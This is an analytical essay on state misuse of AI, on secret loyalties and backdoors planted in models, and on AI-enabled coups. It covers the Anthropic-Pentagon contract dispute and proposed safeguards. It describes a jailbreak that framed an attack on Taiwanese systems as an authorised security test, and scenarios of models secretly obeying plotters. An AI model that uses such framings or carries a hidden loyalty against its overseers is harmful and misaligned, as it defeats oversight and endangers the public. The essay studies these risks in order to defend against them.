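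A loyalty that works without a trigger is much harder to create. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their situation to scheme for someone, though they expect this may change soon. Like developers, the attacker also risks training a model to have a different goal from the one intended. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* raises the possibility of an attacker handing power to a model that seems loyal but has another aim. That should deter a cautious attacker, but according to the essay, many would probably accept a high chance of failure for a small chance of enormous power.

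In January 2026, Forethought judged that questioning a model could probably reveal a secret loyalty, but in May Lamerton and Roger published demonstrations of loyalties that such audits missed. Those loyalties were narrow, whereas Forethought worries most about models that can plan how to take power. A broad loyalty might still be easy to find today, but that is not a good reason to rely on questioning alone.

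In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment, meaning harmful aims that someone has deliberately put into a model, as low. The rest of its misalignment analysis therefore covers only aims that emerge by accident. The company argues that a capable backdoor would be hard to plant without detection, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe this way. thezvi also guesses that the risk is low but does not think this is obvious. Someone might alter a model for a limited purpose and cause much more harm than they intended, so it is only partly reassuring that few people want a catastrophe.

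Anthropic had earlier been less confident about detection. In its February report on sabotage by AI models, it expected backdoors from deliberate tampering with data to be "especially difficult to catch", according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Both assessments can be right if few people try to plant backdoors. But if backdoors are hard to catch, not having found one in Claude is weak evidence that none exists, so the low rating must depend mainly on judgements about attackers' skills and motives. Anthropic's security standard also excludes sophisticated insiders, who are among the people best placed to tamper with training.

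A low rating seems reasonable for loyalties that require a model to scheme, as long as models cannot scheme well. It is harder to justify for simple backdoors, which Banerjee and Aarne consider already feasible.

Some defences also take a long time to build. Forethought warns that companies may have to start work on recording all their training data well before the danger arrives. A company that waits until its models can scheme may be unable to reconstruct what it trained them on, and may already be using them to train the next ones.

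## State programmes for cyber operations, weapons and surveillance

Most people who want to misuse an AI model have to get past a company's safeguards. A state can also pay or order the company to remove them, or train a model without any.

### What sets a state apart

A government can fund a project for decades without expecting a profit. It can give scientists laboratories and test ranges that no criminal group could rent, and classify the work so that revealing it is a crime. It can also write laws that allow its intelligence agencies to tap phones and break into foreign computers, which would be crimes for most people.

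Military use of AI is not misuse in itself. A model that finds missile launchers in satellite images may help protect a city, while a police state could use similar software to find the organisers of a protest. A government can also obey its own rules and still violate human rights law or the laws of war.

States can buy a model or commission one. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI contract from China's military in 2023 and 2024. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties.

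A government may also commandeer a model. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritise defence orders, and in February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without restrictions. It is unclear whether the Act permits this. The most capable states could probably also steal a model's weights.

A state already has hackers, weapons scientists and informers, so a model may add little to what they know. It is more likely to help by letting existing staff do far more work, or by letting a much smaller staff do the same work in greater secrecy.

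### Cyber operations

State hackers could break into well-defended networks long before AI could help them. Their main limit is the number of skilled people they have to look for targets, adapt tools and read stolen material.

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes how much one Chinese contractor group, which the FBI calls QTFY, achieved with hand-built software. From May 2018 to June 2026, the group ran a platform that spread the search for vulnerable machines across many computers. The clients of the company it worked for included China's Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In September 2024, the group broke into US Department of Energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

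AI agents can now do some of the work of a cyber operation. In July 2026 attackers used up to eight agents over four days to map 21 Taiwanese government systems, take over at least 85 accounts and copy more than 2,500 personnel records. They got past the model's safeguards by describing the attack as an authorised security test. The Israeli firm Dream, which published the case, could not identify the model, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not say who was responsible. The case is good evidence of what agents can do against a government, but it does not show who directed them.

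The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported in August that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open-source models. This is the most direct public evidence that hackers working for a state use open-weight models in real operations. But it comes from one firm, and the number of attacks does not show how many succeeded or whether the groups had also hired more people.

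AI can also relieve the shortage of analysts. Anthropic reports that the Russian-linked group that built its operations around Claude used it to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group also spent several days working out the design of a drone's vision system from stolen software. A spy agency that had to choose which stolen mailboxes to read could soon search all of them, although nobody has documented a state doing this across its whole collection.

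### Evidence that militaries run open-weight models

An open-weight model suits a military because it can run on an isolated network, where no foreign company can read the requests or cut off access. The best primary evidence comes from the PLA's purchasing notices.

In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, or simulated network, that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a joint report by two US House committees cites a notice dated 10 July that uses the same two phrases. The committees also found a notice from October 2024 for GLM models on a military office network, and one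 from January 2026 for command-system servers able to run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models over six months in 2025. According to BusinessWorld, Reuters found a dozen such tenders but could not verify all of those Jamestown had seen.

The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that the PLA had very likely adapted models from Meta and Chinese developers for intelligence work. In one patent application, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on five kinds of intelligence, including satellite images and reports from human sources. Chinese military researchers have also trained systems on the outputs of closed American models, according to a review of more than 80 papers and patents reported in AsiaOne's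 *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

A purchasing notice is evidence that a unit wanted a system, but it does not prove that the system arrived, worked or was used in an operation. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. This is only weak evidence that the PLA has not gone beyond testing, because a military would keep operational use secret. The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which develops the GLM models. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, and did not know what the visitors discussed.

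The United States needs open-weight models less because its leading companies supply closed ones for government networks. US agencies have used Claude since 2024, and Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put xAI's Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Once a closed model runs inside such a network, its developer may know as little about how it is used as the developer of a downloaded model would.

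### Weapons development

Before AI, the Soviet Union showed what a state could do with biological weapons. It helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972, and then expanded the programme that the treaty banned. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from several diseases, including anthrax and smallpox.

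In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government kept its biological weapons programme secret by blaming contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies suspected the truth but understood the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

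Skill was scarcer than money or written instructions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a historian of weapons programmes, interviewed former Soviet scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that much of their skill was tacit, learned by working beside someone who already had it. A plant in Kazakhstan needed several years, and specialists from other sites, to reproduce an anthrax weapon that Soviet scientists had already made elsewhere. Difficulties arose in moving from a laboratory sample to large-scale production and in keeping the agent effective until use.

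AI might relieve part of this shortage. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons describes a model that could replace scarce experts, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A state with an established weapons institute may already employ such experts, so a model would probably be most useful to a state that has money and ordinary scientists but no history of developing such weapons.

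A state that has the experts could use AI to keep a programme small. A team of 300 has a hundredth as many potential defectors as a team of 30,000, and needs fewer buildings that a satellite might photograph. This is still a forecast, and there is no public evidence that any state has used a general-purpose model to build a biological weapon. Models now do very well on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, but people still have to run the equipment. The state-supported toxin research that Anthropic found on its service could also have had medical uses.

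Military planners have announced much more about conventional weapons. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set up seven fast-moving projects. One aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Another aims to develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it. The memorandum gives no results for these projects. In it, Hegseth says the department must accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what their users intend.

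The Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists operational planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations among the uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) notes that partly autonomous weapons are in use in Ukraine. None of this shows that a language model has chosen and attacked a target without a person's approval.

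### Surveillance

Governments can collect far more information about people than their staff can read. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 residents, and still relied on a large network of informers.

If ten million people each sent 50 messages a day, reading them all would take nearly 87,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts and spending five seconds on each message. A model that costs ten cents per million tokens could read the same messages for about $1,500 a day, assuming an average of 30 tokens per message. The state would still need access to the messages, but a shortage of analysts would no longer protect people's privacy.

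Accuracy is another limit. Suppose 1,000 of those people are planning a banned protest, and the model flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. Its list would contain 990 organisers and almost 100,000 other people. That would be poor grounds for a warrant, but a government that mainly wanted to frighten its citizens might use the list anyway.

AI can also combine information that reveals little on its own. Amodei notes that US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and argues that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties organisations, told a court how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and what could go wrong if they apply AI to it. These warnings concern what agencies could do and are not evidence that the Pentagon has used Claude for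 mass surveillance of Americans.

Most documented cases of domestic surveillance with AI come from elsewhere. For example, a consultant used Claude to build a phone-monitoring platform for Mali's intelligence service, and a user linked to the Chinese police got targeting advice from Claude. In Mali, the removal of the warrant requirement mattered as much as the software, because a faster way to write dossiers is much more dangerous when no judge has to approve them.

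### Can a supplier's terms bind a state?

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested whether a company can sell a model to a military and still forbid certain uses. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public record of it.

Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

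Hegseth's January memorandum extended the Pentagon's demand to every contract for AI services. It ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language within 180 days and to use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military work. The principle is that elected leaders, through the law, should decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on practical grounds as well, arguing that a supplier with control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its product.

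Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions but made exceptions for surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI, so AI surveillance could be lawful and still threaten basic liberties, and that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets alone. Amodei did not rule out fully autonomous weapons permanently, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable.

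On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would name the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation that followed in March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

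The two sides also disagreed about basic facts.

| Question | Pentagon's account | Anthropic's account | Evidence in Lin's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude during an operation? | It might disable or alter the model | It cannot access, change or shut down a deployed model | The government offered no evidence against this and retreated from its claim of a "backdoor" |
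| Did Anthropic want to approve operations? | It sought an "approval role" | It never objected to a particular operation | An official said the Pentagon would have had to call Anthropic for an exception to its limits |
| Did it question a real operation? | An executive did so during active operations | It had no objection to that use | The official named no attempt to stop the operation |

In August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had misused a law meant for saboteurs. She noted that officials were still negotiating with the company after designating it and later discussed work with its Mythos model. She also held that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier.

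A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different supply chain law. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in military systems was a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the majority's view, the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential and had not punished Anthropic for its opinions. Before this decision, a senior official had insisted that the designation remained in force despite Lin's ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

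On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case.

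Whatever the courts decide, the contract was a weak barrier to misuse. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The military version of Claude gave requests a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block requests. A secret breach would have become known only if someone inside the government had disclosed it.

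Refusals trained into the model are harder for a government to ignore. The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped to fix the problem once it knew, which suggests that built-in restrictions also depend on the supplier's willingness to keep them. A state that holds a model's weights could remove the restrictions itself.

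Anthropic's terms forced the Pentagon to make its demand openly and to give up a supplier whose product Hegseth credited with "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon would lose more if every leading company insisted on the same limits. But Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and a determined government could use an open-weight model instead. A supplier's refusal can therefore delay a state and alert the public, but it can't reliably prevent the uses it objects to.

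### Attribution and deterrence

A state may hold back if it expects others to identify its operations and respond. After investigators traced QTFY's tools, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind them in August 2026. By then the group had been active for eight years.

AI could make cyberattacks harder to attribute. Anthropic was able to study the Russian-linked group's methods because the group used Anthropic's servers. If hackers run DeepSeek on their own machines, no company has logs to share. Anyone can download a Chinese model, so finding one in an attack is weak evidence of who launched it. Investigators still have other evidence, including the servers an attacker rents, the targets it chooses and sources inside foreign governments.

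States may not be deterred from spying even when it can be traced to them with certainty, because most powerful states spy and few want to set a precedent for severe punishment. Deterrence is more credible against an attack that kills people or shuts down a power grid. It does little to prevent repression at home, where the victims are the government's own citizens.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China partly to slow China's military development. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* concludes from purchasing documents that the People's Liberation Army seeks American-designed chips and uses language models trained on American hardware. It argues that relaxing the controls would help China build military AI.

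The controls are better suited to limiting the training of new models than to stopping the use of existing ones. Twenty chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold the weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models. Serving many users would take more, but a military could gather a few dozen chips far more easily than the many thousands needed for a leading training run.

The main objection to chip controls is that they give China a strong reason to replace American chips. Reuters found demand for Huawei's chips among PLA affiliates, although it is hard to say how much of that demand the controls created. The controls also hurt Chinese hospitals and businesses that have nothing to do with the military. The case for the controls is strongest if a delay of a year or two gives other countries time to prepare, and weaker if the aim is to deny China military AI permanently.

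### Agreements and verification

States could agree to ban certain uses, such as AI-designed biological weapons, or to limit the training of very capable models. Such agreements can fail without inspections. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued under the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal system for verifying compliance. Negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheating and expose defence and commercial secrets.

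Limits on training would be easier to verify than limits on use. A large training run needs a data centre whose buildings and power supply are hard to hide, and inspectors could count its chips. They could not easily find a finished model running on 20 chips in a military basement, or tell from its weights whether officers use it to plan a vaccination campaign or an attack. An agreement on training would also have to account for models already available to download.

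Outsiders often cannot tell whether a rival's programme is defensive. Soldiers can use a cyber range to practise repelling attacks, and scientists may study a dangerous virus to make a vaccine. A government that assumes the worst may start its own offensive programme, which then appears to confirm its rival's fears. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that Soviet officials did not believe the United States had really given up biological weapons in 1969. Inspections cannot guarantee compliance, but they can reduce suspicion if each side lets the other see enough.

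Anthropic's policy recommends security around RAND's SL4 once models can automate research in fields such as weapons development, but says that actors bound by a credible shared safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights. This exception could give governments an incentive to join such a regime, though they would probably want a long record of successful inspections before relaxing their security against other members.

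### Procurement rules, courts and legislatures

A government can restrain its own agencies through purchasing rules. These could require a military to test each model for reliability, keep records of its use that an inspector can read, and have a named person approve every strike. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test new versions of Claude before the military uses them, so independent testing does not have to make a model unusable.

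But the people who write purchasing rules can usually rewrite them. The January memorandum used procurement to remove limits set by suppliers, directed officials to deploy new models within 30 days of public release, and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The most important limits therefore belong in legislation, which an official cannot waive alone.

Courts can enforce those limits only when someone brings a case. Anthropic could sue because the government had announced its punishment publicly, but a person whose messages an AI system has secretly read may never find out. Judges also often defer to the government on security. In April the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation because the judges did not want to interfere with how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

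A legislature can act without waiting for a victim to sue. Congress, for example, could require agencies to get a warrant before buying records of Americans' movements, and the requirement would apply whichever model an agency used to analyse them. Members of Congress would still need access to classified programmes to check compliance. Such a law would not protect people abroad, and a legislature controlled by the ruling party is unlikely to pass one.

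## Seizing power from inside a company or government

Court rulings, laws and contracts restrain a leader only while other people are willing to enforce them. With sufficiently capable AI, a leader might no longer need those people's cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, could use such AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

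In a military coup, officers seize the government by force or the threat of it, while in an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on their own power until none remain. In the August 2025 AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela, which he says went from a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century to an authoritarian state by 2020.

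### Why a coup needs cooperation

Rulers depend on soldiers to use force, on officials to carry out decisions and on workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist. In a mature democracy, officers expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution, so they rarely attempt a coup. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI that could do all these jobs would remove this check. Whoever decided which orders the AI obeyed would then hold power that millions of people now share.

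Coup plotters don't need the support of most of the army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups by what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so the plotters occupy some important buildings, announce on the radio that the generals support them, and wait. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers who dislike the new rulers may still obey, because each believes the others have accepted the change. Davidson thinks a plotter might win in a similar way if 10% of a country's military AI systems secretly obeyed the plotter and the rest did nothing during a confusing crisis.

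Staying in power takes wider support than seizing it. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ran the country. A government that could replace unhappy workers with AI would have less reason to give way.

### The abilities the argument assumes

Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses top human experts in skills including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they wrote that this would require AI far more advanced than any then available.

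They expect such systems to be numerous. According to one projection, the largest AI company will have enough hardware for about 10²³ calculations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed as much computing power as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) copies. Even the low figure is more than seven times the 130,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

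These abilities are unlikely to arrive at the same time. Models such as Mythos Preview are already very good at hacking. Davidson expected strategic planning to come later than coding, because the results of a plan take much longer to check. In 2025 AI was also much worse at controlling robots than at coding. A plotter might therefore be able to hack a government's systems years before being able to replace its soldiers with robots.

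### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. AI could be openly loyal to a leader, obeying that person instead of the law or an institution. Someone could plant a secret loyalty in it during training. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems. How each would help a plotter depends on the position the plotter already holds.

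| | Head of state | Military official | Company leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | Demands that military and government AI obey the president, as officials already do | Has the systems in their command answer to them alone | Replaces staff with AI that obeys only the chief executive |
| Secret loyalty | Has less need of one, because a president can claim obedience openly | Has one added while the military is buying or setting up its software | Needs one to control weapons or officials, having no right to command them |
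| Exclusive access | Centralises AI development, or demands access on security grounds | Is one of the few officers cleared to use the best hacking tools | Has it by default, since the company uses its models before anyone else |

The risk factors can also reinforce each other. A chief executive whose researchers were all obedient AI systems could order them to plant a secret loyalty in the next model, and no human engineer would be there to refuse.

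Davidson thinks AI that is openly loyal to a leader could be enough on its own for that leader to seize power. During a confrontation with a rival country, a president might insist that military robots simply follow orders, as weapons always have. Once there were enough robots, the president could ignore a court ruling and order the robots to clear away protesters. The president would need the political strength to overcome objections while the military was still buying the robots, but would not need better AI than anyone else had, because the plan is obvious.

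In July 2025 Davidson guessed that the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States over the next 30 years was about 10%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. Without AI, Davidson would have put the risk of a coup at around 2%. These are personal judgements, not based on a model or a record of similar events, and Davidson declined to give a figure for the next five years.

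A later estimate concerns a more extreme outcome, in which fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance of this at about 23%, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. Neither this number nor the earlier one is precise enough to decide a policy, but both writers consider the danger far from negligible.

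Davidson also thinks AI-enabled coups are a more important risk than terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, though he has not studied the comparison in depth. Very few people want to kill everyone, but many want more power, and some of those will control advanced AI. A successful coup could also last indefinitely if the new rulers no longer needed anyone's help.

### Where a plot could fail

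**Physical force** is the greatest difficulty for a company leader, who has no army. The leader could plant a secret loyalty in AI that designs or runs the military's weapons. But Davidson expects a modern military to use hundreds of specialised systems rather than copies of a single model. The secret loyalty would have to work across all of them and survive reviews by contractors and by security staff who are already looking for foreign sabotage. Davidson thinks this may be impossible.

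The other option would be to build weapons in secret. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company with so many automated factories and general-purpose robots that it could quickly switch to making armed drones. Even a brilliant design needs materials, electricity and a site that nobody inspects, so this route depends on the most speculative claims about what AI could do.

A company leader trying to seize power also has to overcome government opposition. nonplus puts the routes that involve only company leaders at about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which supports this reasoning. But a president could use the same authority to take control of a model. Most of the risk in nonplus's estimate involves a head of government, and one of the two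 largest routes is a democratic leader working with a leading AI company.

The owners of computer hardware could also obstruct a plot. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. A developer that rents its computers could lose access to them if the owner became suspicious. This would be little protection against Google, which develops its own models, or against a government that could give orders to all three companies.

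**The size of a project's lead** matters because rivals with similar AI could expose a plot or defend against it. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that the top companies are only a few months apart, but argues that the same gap would matter much more once AI sped up AI research. If research became ten times faster, a three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at the old pace. At Anthropic, AI had not yet doubled the pace of research by August 2026, so a three-month lead there would still be worth less than six months of progress at the old pace.

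Nobody has shown how large a lead in AI would be enough to seize power. A plotter would have to use better software to gain control of weapons or institutions before rivals caught up, and building factories and buying military equipment usually take years. A short lead might be enough for a cyberattack during a crisis, but probably not for building an army. If a country's military adopted robots that were openly loyal to its president, the president would not need a lead.

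Other countries might resist too. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that not even the most powerful government makes all the world's important decisions. Someone who seized one country would still face other states, some with nuclear weapons. That limits how far the new rulers' power could spread, but it would not help the people already living under them.

**Institutions may adapt.** Courts, opposition parties and journalists can also use AI, for example to find an illegal order among thousands of documents. 80,000 Hours also suggests that AI could make government more transparent, and that competition could leave many groups with strong models. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that institutions will adapt automatically. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar notes that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed.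 A court that takes a year to hear a case could not restrain a leader whose AI staff carried out a new policy every day.

Hadshar also worries about power becoming concentrated without any obvious coup. Elections might continue and most people might get richer while a handful of people make the important decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence even if nobody plotted to take it. Governments have had practical reasons to look after their citizens, who work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Those reasons would weaken if AI did most of the work and taxes on AI companies paid for the state. Rules against coups would do little to prevent this loss of influence, though the loss would make a later coup easier.

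**Public resistance** is strongest while the economy still needs people. Davidson and colleagues expect strikes to lose their force once AI can replace the strikers. A plotter whose robot soldiers could disperse protesters would still be vulnerable to a general strike if robots could not also replace nurses and electricians. A coup that relied only on force would therefore be much less secure if it came before most work was automated.

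### What restricted models such as Mythos change

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, a few people gained control over who could use its unusually strong hacking abilities. A model like this could reduce the number of skilled people needed to seize power. A small group might use it to cut off communications or spread false orders during a disputed election, when confusion could decide which side soldiers supported.

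This makes the hacking route more plausible than it was in 2025, but Mythos lacks most of the abilities that Davidson and colleagues assume. Their hacking scenario also requires a military that already relies on autonomous weapons, which the attackers would hijack. Replacing a government is also far harder than disrupting it.

The exclusive access didn't last long either. By the end of August the public could buy a filtered model of the same class or download GLM-5.3. Anthropic still keeps its stronger Model 2 from outsiders, but its employees use it widely, so this is not the extreme case of a single leader with sole access.

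Davidson and colleagues had recommended giving strong hacking abilities first to people who secure critical systems, and Project Glasswing did roughly that. But Anthropic chose the members. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons but objects to letting a handful of companies decide, in the name of safety, who can work with the best models. Publishing the criteria for access and letting an outside body hear appeals would answer part of this objection without making the model available to criminals.

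### Models that refuse illegal orders

If AI replaces people who can refuse an order, developers could train it to refuse as well. Davidson and colleagues want models to follow the law and to decline to help with coups. They want a separate ban on models helping anyone bypass a developer's security or plant a secret loyalty, because planting one may be legal. Cotra would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and have a third party check that they do.

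A model may not recognise that it is helping with a coup, since some steps, such as planning a lobbying campaign, are legal. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies also review users' activity over many sessions. They suggest that models alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. The alerts would have to reach someone the plotter could not fire, and people would soon ignore them if false alarms were frequent.

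Refusals also don't stop someone who can retrain the model or use a version that doesn't refuse. Davidson and colleagues suggest testing the whole system realistically, by having a team inside the company try to get hold of an unguarded model and plant a secret loyalty. If the team succeeded, a chief executive probably could too.

Publishing a model's rules lets outsiders object if the rules favour one person. Publication does not prove that the model follows them, so Davidson and colleagues want developers to publish test results as well. For military systems, they propose that developers publish a redacted version of the rules and show the full version to several trusted bodies.

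Davidson and colleagues also hoped that suppliers could write such limits into government contracts, since a government cannot change a contract's terms on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this protection can be weak.

### Who counts as a legitimate authority

A rule to follow the law works best when everyone agrees what the law is. The US president is commander-in-chief of the armed forces, so a lawyer could argue that military robots should obey the president's orders. Davidson thinks this would violate the intention of the Constitution, which limits the president's control of the military, but is not confident that the text forbids it, since the framers had no reason to write rules for a robot army.

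Suppose two candidates both claim to have won an election, and a court supports one while the legislature supports the other. If military AI obeys the sitting president, it may help a loser stay in office. If it obeys the court, its developer has in effect decided a constitutional question in advance. If it refuses both sides, it would still help whichever side had other forces. A few systems loyal to a plotter could also succeed because the rest did nothing.

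An executive coup may also consist entirely of legal steps. A leader can appoint loyal judges and have a friendly legislature change the rules. A model that followed the law as it stood would help with every step. In a country where the law already gives one person nearly unlimited power, such a model would strengthen that person's rule. Its developer could instead train it to protect democracy more broadly, but then a private company would decide which policies of an elected government were undemocratic.

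Procedural rules rely less on a model's judgement. Davidson and colleagues suggest that large groups of autonomous weapons should act only when several officials approve, possibly with a court able to veto the order. Alternatively, each officer could command only a few weapons, so that a general would still need the cooperation of many people. They also raise the more speculative idea of banning AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, so that human soldiers would have to respond to any domestic uprising. The ban would leave the decision to use force to people who could refuse, though it would not settle who the rightful president was.

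### Sharing strong models

Exclusive access ends when other people get equally strong AI. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. That would prevent a company from building a secret lead, but it would also put dangerous abilities on the market as soon as staff started using them. A company could sell a filtered version, but then the most dangerous abilities would remain exclusive to the company.

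Davidson and colleagues would share different abilities with different groups.

| Ability | Who should have access or oversight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Several government bodies oversee the work, with no wide access | Wide access would help terrorists and hostile states |
| Hacking | Defenders of critical systems first, then others | Defenders need time to repair flaws |
| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors | They need it to find sophisticated secret loyalties |
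| Political and military strategy | The public if possible, otherwise all major parties, staff and auditors | No side should have much better advice than its opponents |

Sharing access among a few bodies is a better compromise than full release or sole control. Giving a weapons-design model to three government bodies instead of one adds little risk of terrorism and makes it much harder for one official to use the model secretly. This works only if the three are independent, which they would not be if the same president could dismiss all three heads.

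Governments could also try to keep several companies at the same level of AI capability. Cotra warns that this would be hard to arrange and that a closer race would leave developers less time to make their models safe. Merging all the leading companies into one national project might ease the race and improve security, but Davidson and colleagues advise against it unless other risks make it necessary. A single project could have such a large lead that nobody outside it could check its models for secret loyalties.

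### Several suppliers and legislative oversight

Buying military AI from several companies limits what one corrupt supplier can do, but only if the companies also use different AI to design their products. Even then, a country with five equal suppliers would get 20% of its systems from each, and Davidson thinks 10% might be enough for a coup if the other systems did nothing. The other systems therefore need clear instructions for responding to an attack by one group. Davidson and colleagues also recommend off-switches that people control and that work even if the AI does not cooperate.

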